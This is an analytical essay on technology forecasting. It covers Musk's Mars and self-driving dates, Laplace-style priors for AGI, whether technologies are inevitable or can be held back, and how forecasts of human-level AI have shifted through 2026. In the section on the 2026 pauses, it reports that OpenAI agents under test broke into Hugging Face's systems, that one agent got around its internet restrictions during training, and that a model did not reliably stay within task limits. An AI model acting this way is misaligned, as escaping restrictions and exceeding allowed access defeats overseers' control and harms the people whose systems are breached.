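Musk's forecasts of self-driving cars do badly on this test. He renewed them each year, and four of them, made in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, cover successive periods. A sound forecaster who gave each an even chance would miss all four one time in 16. If the forecaster was 80% sure of each, as phrases like "for sure" suggest Musk was, the chance of missing all four would be one in 625.

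His Mars dates give a weaker result. In 2009 he named 2020 or 2025, and in December 2020 he named 2026. He has made at least a dozen forecasts, but only these two follow one another and have both failed. Even a sound forecaster would miss two median dates in a row a quarter of the time. He also sometimes moved the date earlier, as in 2017 and 2024. The strongest evidence against him is how sure he was of 2026.

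### Musk's slippage rate

The midpoint of Musk's 2009 forecast is the middle of 2022. In March 2025 he wrote that people might land as soon as 2029, "although 2031 is more likely", in a post reproduced by Latin Times (2025). His date therefore moved about 8.5 years in 16, a slippage rate of 0.53. If the rate holds, the wait shrinks by only 0.47 years each year. For a wait of *w* years and a slippage rate of *s*, the date and the calendar meet after

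*w* / (1 − *s*) years.

With *w* = 6 this is 12.8 years, so people would land on Mars around 2038.

A sound forecaster can have a slippage rate of about a half. Someone who thought in 2009 that a landing was equally likely at any time until 2036 would have forecast mid-2022, and by 2025 would have moved the date to mid-2030, very close to what Musk did. But in 2009 SpaceX had only just put its first small rocket into orbit, and this person would have had to think a landing as likely in 2010 as in 2030. We can't use the slippage rate to tell this forecaster from one who was too optimistic, because it leaves out what they knew about rockets.

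The 2038 date is only an illustration, because it depends heavily on which of Musk's statements one picks.

| Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slippage rate | Implied landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: middle of 2022 | March 2025: 2029 | 0.41 | 2032 |
| 2009: middle of 2022 | March 2025: 2031 | 0.53 | 2038 |
| 2009: 2020 | March 2025: 2031 | 0.69 | 2044 |
| December 2020: 2026 | July 2026: 2032 | 1.07 | Never |

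Even statements made close together can differ by years. In December 2021 Musk told a podcast that people would land on Mars in five to ten years. Space Explored's *Elon Musk says humans will be on Mars in 2029* (2022) reports that he told TIME in the same month that he would be surprised if it took more than five. The calculation also assumes that the wait will keep shrinking at the same pace, although Musk's date has slipped much faster since 2020 than before. And it assumes that people will eventually land on Mars, which is part of what the forecast was supposed to establish.

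### Laplace's rule and AI

Slippage rates can only be calculated for forecasters with a record. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance of success from a run of failures alone. In his own example, someone who has seen the sun rise on *n* days, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same rule, a technology that has failed to arrive in *n* years has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of arriving next year. The rule is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the observed record.

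Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had failed for 64 years. The chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures, up to 2036, was

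65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

which left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule is linked to Turchi's joke because after *n* years of failure it gives a median wait of *n* + 1 years, about as long as the time already spent. In 2020 it would have put the median date for AGI at 2085, and each further year of failure would have moved that date two years later.

Davidson didn't trust the 20%, because Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the start. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. By that rule, the scientists at Dartmouth should have been 91% confident of reaching AGI within ten years. The result also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to take. The ten-year chance rises to 99% if each month counts as an attempt, and falls to 83% if each attempt takes two years.

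Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/*N*. After *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the other values give very different answers.

| Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Median date, as of 2020 |
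|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 2085 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 2133 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3083 |

The starting chance matters more than anything else in the method. Davidson favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, based on several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious field of science was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failures missing from such a list, he assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives 1/300. Another class was famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about one in 170 each year. He thought all of these arguments were fairly weak and considered the conjectures the least relevant.

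He also had to decide what counts as an attempt. Counting each year as one attempt treats 1960 and 2020 as equally productive, although far more people worked on AI in 2020, with far more computing power. If each 1% increase in the total research done counts as an attempt, his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system counts, it rises to 15%, because he expected that power to keep growing quickly. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 matters less, raising the 4.2% only to 4.8%.

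Davidson averaged the three ways of counting, assigned a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams and stresses how subjective the choice of reference classes is.

Under this method, AI's past failures should greatly lower the forecasts only of people who were confident to begin with. A starting yearly chance of 1/300 falls only to 1/364 after 64 years without AGI, while Laplace's 1/2 falls to 1/66. Someone who now thinks AGI by 2036 is much less than 5% likely must therefore have other reasons, such as a belief that the problem would always have taken centuries.

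Davidson designed the estimate for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and was told once a year how many researchers were working on AI, how much computing power they were using, and that nobody had built AGI. The estimate therefore leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made it too high for the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but forecasters in 2026 have different systems to judge.

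## Is any technology bound to arrive?

People can stay certain that a technology will arrive no matter how many predicted dates pass, so their certainty must rest on something other than the record of forecasts. Believers make three serious arguments: several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, some technologies improve steadily for decades, and competitors overtake anyone who forgoes a technology.

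### Inventions that people made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Ten years later Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same cheap way to make aluminium. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 such cases in their article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* If Bell had never lived, people would still have had telephones at about the same time.

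Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that independent discoveries of the same thing suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. But he pointed out that the records usually leave out people who tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders pay only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for a while.

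The historian of science Derek de Solla Price worked out what this could mean in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose 1,000 discoveries are within reach and 1,000 scientists each make one of them, picked at random. The share of discoveries that exactly *k* scientists make is then about

e^(−1) / *k*!

Price compared this with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had counted.

| Scientists who make the same discovery | Model, out of 1,000 | Merton's count |
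|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits well up to four, yet in it more than a third of the discoveries are never made. So scientists can often duplicate each other's work and still miss many discoveries. Real scientists crowd towards promising problems, and a later generation can find what an earlier one missed, though this can take a long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until three botanists reached similar results in 1900.

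An invention can also fail to spread even when several groups make it at about the same time. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968, and the British and French Concorde followed two months later. The two are as close to simultaneous as anything on Ogburn and Thomas's list, but no airline offers supersonic flights today. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that an invention was near, but much weaker evidence that people would use it.

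### Trends that look automatic

Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, continued partly because chip makers kept it going through joint roadmaps, though it held for so long that it came to look like a fact of nature. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Gordon Moore used the law to direct research, sell chips and beat rivals. His company, Intel, depended on other companies' materials and machines, so he and his associates promoted the law across the industry and established the roadmaps. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government working on the American roadmap.

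IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* adds that these organisations needed a shared target because they couldn't fully see each other's work. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The chip-industry executive Walden Rhines disagrees. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports his argument that the cost of an electronic switch was already falling in the same way when switches were vacuum tubes, long before anyone had a roadmap. He attributes this to a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the fall is 20%, the cost after *d* doublings is

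0.8^*d* of the original cost,

which is 11% after ten doublings.

Rhines is probably right that Moore didn't create the whole trend. But a learning curve lowers costs only while people keep making the product. If they stop after total output has doubled three times, the cost stays at about half of what it was at the start. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes something like this in nuclear power. Plants became cheaper at first as companies built more of them. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

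### Competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe made the most careful version of the argument from competition. He argued that societies can choose their technologies, but those whose choices leave them poorer or weaker lose wars and markets or copy their rivals. Over centuries, the survivors come to use similar technologies, whatever they would have preferred. Dafoe accepts that people's choices matter a great deal over shorter periods and in particular places. *Dilemmas of Determinism* likewise says that people disagree about determinism partly because they work at different scales, since historians tend to study cases closely and philosophers have made broader claims.

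Japan's history fits Dafoe's argument. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, though historians dispute how strictly. They had ended the country's civil wars and faced little threat from abroad. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

But the argument only works when the abstainer loses something that a competitor gains. An airline that did without Concorde lost very little.

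### Technologies that people held back

President Kennedy started an American programme to build a supersonic airliner in 1963, and Boeing won the contest to design it. The Senate voted against further funding in March 1971, by 51 votes to 46, after opponents objected to the aircraft's cost, noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde still flew across the Atlantic, but it burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and only British Airways and Air France used it regularly. They retired it in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people. Politicians and regulators held supersonic travel back, but it would probably have stayed rare even if they hadn't.

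**Nuclear rockets.** American engineers tested about 20 reactors for rockets in Nevada between 1959 and 1972. The engines heated hydrogen and expelled it at about 8 km/s, nearly twice the exhaust speed of the best chemical engines. By the rocket equation, a nuclear ship leaving Earth orbit for Mars would need about 0.6 tonnes of propellant for each tonne it sent, compared with 1.4 for a chemical ship, before counting the nuclear ship's heavier engine and tanks. The Nixon administration cancelled the programme in January 1973, mainly because it had no Mars expedition to use the engines on. The American military research agency DARPA later revived the idea but dropped it in 2025.

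**Human cloning.** Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human baby. Many governments banned human cloning, scientists objected that the method often kills or harms the animals, and few people want a clone.

People often argue that such restraint can't last because one person is enough to break it. If 50 laboratories could have cloned a baby, and each had a 1% chance of doing so every year, the chance that none would do it in 25 years would be 0.99^1250, or about four in a million. Each laboratory's yearly chance must have been much lower than 1%, presumably because the same laws, professional norms and lack of demand discouraged them all.

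The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which people could expect to gain from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. Nuclear rockets wouldn't qualify, since the government gave them up to save money. AI Impacts has studied three cases in detail.

| Technology | Possible benefit | Who held it back, and how |
|---|---|---|
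| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Governments, often under public pressure, banned plants or adopted costly safety rules |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | Vaccines perhaps more than a month sooner | Medical ethics boards, which take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

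These figures are rough, and AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is whether anyone in particular would have received the benefits. A vaccine maker, for example, might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. If the people who held back had little to gain, the cases don't show that anyone resisted a strong temptation.

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because governments thought their survival might depend on them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and notes that they abandoned most of them (Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022)). South Africa even dismantled six finished bombs. Treaties helped, and so did American promises to defend allies, which made it less risky for those allies to go without the bomb. This shows that most countries can do without a technology, but not that the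 whole world can prevent one, since nine countries have the bomb.

Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget those that stayed on paper. He has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need more study. One is the decline of early electric cars, which he attributes to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. A researcher looking for restraint will also find some technologies that failed because they weren't good enough.

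Some forecasts may have failed because people chose not to pursue the technology. Mining with nuclear explosives was one of the failed forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists construction with nuclear explosives as a possible case of such restraint. The American government had set off test blasts for such purposes, so the forecasters were right that it was feasible, but they were wrong about what the public would accept.

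### Does restraint only delay a technology?

A determinist can reply that people will build all these things eventually. Some restraints have already weakened. A taboo on research into cooling the planet broke in 2006, and AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land.

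But this reply is weaker than it seems. Suppose restraint lowers the yearly chance that someone builds a technology from 5% to 0.5%. The median wait rises from about 14 years to 138, so people who oppose the technology, and their children, would probably never see it. During that time other inventions may remove the reason for building it. DARPA dropped its nuclear rocket partly because cheaper launches had made the engine less useful. He Jiankui's case also shows that one violation need not start a trend, since a Chinese court sent him to prison and other scientists condemned the work.

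AI may be harder to hold back than most of these technologies. Maas thinks restraint has been easier when a project takes many years to pay off, has no profitable uses in the meantime and belongs to a single institution. None of this describes AI well. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is hard to hide. It also notes that a single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint in most countries would not be enough.

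Governments and companies have delayed AI before. In the early 1990s, DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

### What the senators heard

Leach grouped passages of testimony from the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 into themes, and one of the three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone can get the algorithms and send software anywhere. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented his company's choice as one between releasing AI gradually and building it in secret before releasing it all at once. He never said that AI was inevitable, but Leach points out that both options assume OpenAI will build it.

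At the second hearing, in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the pause in AI development that experts had called for, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Leach quotes examples chosen as representative, but doesn't report how many statements fit each theme or whether a second person checked the sorting. The paper also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Senator Cory Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally did, so he can't have taken the image from Dally. Two witnesses at Blumenthal's hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Two months later,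 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models, so Blumenthal evidently thought regulation was possible even though he thought a pause was unlikely.

Leach's better point is that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that strict rules would stop innovation. These claims are consistent only if the rules would change who builds AI but not whether anyone does. In that case, senators have to ask what their own country would lose by holding back, and whether other countries could agree to hold back too.

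### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). We would expect this change if Dafoe's argument is right.

That summer several companies slowed down anyway. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

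On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace AI and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

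Later that month an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company then paused training and some other uses of its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

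Others rejected a general slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the industry didn't need one, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026). The Associated Press reported on 29 September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 30 September Google announced a new frontier model, though it restricted access at first.

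These events show that a company can stop planned work that would have earned money, even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that the industry can stop, because each pause covered only one company's models and followed specific safety problems. None was the industry-wide pause that Blumenthal had doubted would happen, and OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

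### How the belief can make itself true

People may accept a change more readily if they think nobody can stop it. In a 2012 experiment, the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons had people read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower them, and others that it probably would but could still decide against it. Compared with a comparison group that read neither statement, those told the change was certain liked it more, and those told it could still be stopped liked it less. In 2018 Laurin reported a similar effect among San Francisco residents, who viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before.

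So telling the public that AI is inevitable might reduce opposition, but only among people who fully believe it. It might increase opposition among people who have a little doubt. The experiments concerned laws, though, and nobody can guarantee a technology the way a government can guarantee a speed limit.

Companies can also make the belief true by acting on it. Imagine two AI companies that each decide whether to hold back or race. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the company choosing.

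| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If both companies believe the race is inevitable, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right, but if both expect restraint, both will hold back. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could help by giving each company better evidence of what the other was doing.

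But suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* however much the company trusts its rival. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for example with a law that penalises racing, because changing what the companies believe would not be enough.

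## How have forecasts of human-level AI moved?

Whether an AI company races or holds back depends partly on how close it thinks human-level AI is. Researchers have predicted dates for it since the 1950s. For decades those dates kept moving later, but since about 2022 most have moved earlier.

### The first dates

In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the 1960 forecast as a warning about forecasts.

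Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

That same year, the statistician I. J. Good used a trend instead. He took an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and arrived at 1993, give or take ten years. His estimate of about a trillion neurons was more than ten times too high by today's count. The correct number would have given him an even earlier date and a slightly worse forecast.

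In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had not lived up to its promises, and the government cut most of its funding for the field. American funders became more sceptical too. A second boom, built on programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers call the periods of reduced funding and interest that followed each boom "AI winters".

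Simon's milestone is close to the one in the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers in the latest survey, in December 2024, gave a median date of 2042. That is 62 years after Simon's date of 1980, and the survey took place 64 years after his forecast, so the slippage rate is 0.97, almost the same as in the joke about fusion power. The figure is rough because it compares one enthusiast's forecast with a survey median.

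Expertise was a poor guide to AI's progress in those years. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference expected significant progress if a carefully chosen group worked together for a summer. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, argued that the field would run into trouble. Dreyfus was much closer to what happened, although *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters.

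### A misread column

The best-known study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), seemed to show that this was a general rule. It covered 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, which other researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates were often fifty years apart.

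Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about these forecasts. One is that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death. They found some support for the other joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 forecasts labelled as coming from experts, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They concluded that experts and non-experts forecast in much the same way.

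In 2016 AI Impacts pointed out that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. It had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, where "expert authority" meant that the forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. 62 forecasts had this entry, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

The mistake put many people in the wrong group. An AI researcher who gave reasons counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 Life article, counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups, so the study partly compared people with themselves.

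Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers, who work specifically on general intelligence, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more. Armstrong also warned that the data were extremely sparse. The percentages could come from as few as 13 forecasts by AGI researchers and 8 by the others.

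Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed forecasts is weak evidence that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. They found 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, and these had named dates about as far ahead as the rest. But forecasts that had failed by 2012, when the study came out, were bound to have fairly short horizons. A forecast made in 1970 for 2030, for example, couldn't have failed yet.

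Nine years after the correction, Shah and colleagues still repeated the mistaken finding that expert forecasts are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions". They used it to argue against trusting any single date too much, but the wide disagreement between forecasters is enough to support that argument.

### What AI researchers answer

Surveys are better evidence than collected quotations because they include researchers who never publish a predicted date. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the AI Impacts series of surveys, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a separate survey from 2019.

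| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 (slightly different milestone) | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the median date hardly moved, as we would expect if a known amount of work were proceeding on schedule. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 it became about thirteen years earlier, most likely because OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period.

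Before that, some researchers had become more pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues contacted the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their median date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, though the group was too small to rule out chance. Forecasts of particular achievements moved earlier in the same period. In 2016 researchers expected an AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Many evidently thought that language programs were improving quickly but not that this brought human-level AI closer.

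The median date moved 19 years earlier in the eight and a half years from 2016 to the end of 2024, a slippage rate of −2.2. By the formula used earlier for Musk's Mars dates, the median date would equal the current year around 2030. This calculation is no more reliable than the Mars one, because most of the movement happened in little more than a year.

The wording of the question also strongly affects the forecast. In the 2024 survey, researchers forecast 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the gap exists because the occupation question also requires companies to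 adopt the machines. But the questionnaire told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

Both dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for automating every occupation went from 2164 to 2116. Answers also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In the 2019 survey, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% predicted waits 57% shorter than those asked how likely AI was within a fixed number of years.

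The organisers invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading journals or conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers responded.

### How the dates have moved since

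Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions.

| Forecaster and milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra: AI with an impact like the industrial revolution | 2052 (made in 2020) | 2040 (2022) | Earlier |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | About 2027 (early 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) | Later |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI rapidly improving itself | 2027 (2024) | 2028 (April 2025) | Later |
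| Kokotajlo: fully automated coding | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Earlier |
| Kokotajlo: superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | Earlier |
| Demis Hassabis: AGI | 2030–2035 (December 2025) | 2028–2029 (October 2026) | Earlier |

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the date for "weakly general AI" may be moving later because of how the question defines the milestone. A single system has to pass several tests, including one on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a conversation test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a contest that last ran in 2019. Users may expect a long wait before anyone runs the tests, even if a system could already pass them. Their median date for a more demanding "general" system was October 2032.

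Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. By then his median forecast was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because it would be "annoying to change". The most likely year can come well before the median, since a forecast can be too early by many more years than it can be too late. Many readers took the title as the date the team expected.

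In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

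The model relied on time horizons, a measure from the research group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time or at some other chosen rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much faster AI makes the companies' engineers. If engineers work *u* times as fast as without AI, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, they reach a speed-up of *U* after

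*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Suppose full automation corresponds to engineers working ten times as fast as they do now. If their speed doubles every four months, full automation is about 13 months away. If it instead requires them to work thirty times as fast, and their speed doubles every eight months, it is about 39 months away. These numbers are invented, but it would be hard to rule out either set, and the dates differ by more than two years.

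On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, after four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by exactly how much.

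Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to the report. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, this means that AI alone multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which the group says is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In April, Kokotajlo had forecast that automated coding, an easier milestone, would arrive only in mid-2028.

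People outside Anthropic have little evidence for such a large change. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and worries that some people are overreacting. He also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, so forecasters should have changed their dates sooner. If he is right, they were slow to respond to the news, like the economic forecasters Nordhaus studied.

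Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways, unlike NASA's dates for Artemis. But his changes have come in runs. He moved his dates later twice, then earlier three times, counting a slight change in August. Five changes are too few to tell whether he also reacts slowly.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these forecasters rely too much on tests. Data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI show it completing much shorter tasks than the tests suggest. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. The results may differ because the companies do, or because AI is improving faster on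 well-defined tests than on ordinary work. The second explanation seems more likely, since METR's estimate also came from well-specified tests.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer". According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, so his public dates may not be neutral. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that news outlets disagree about his earlier estimates, so the December date may exaggerate how far he has moved.

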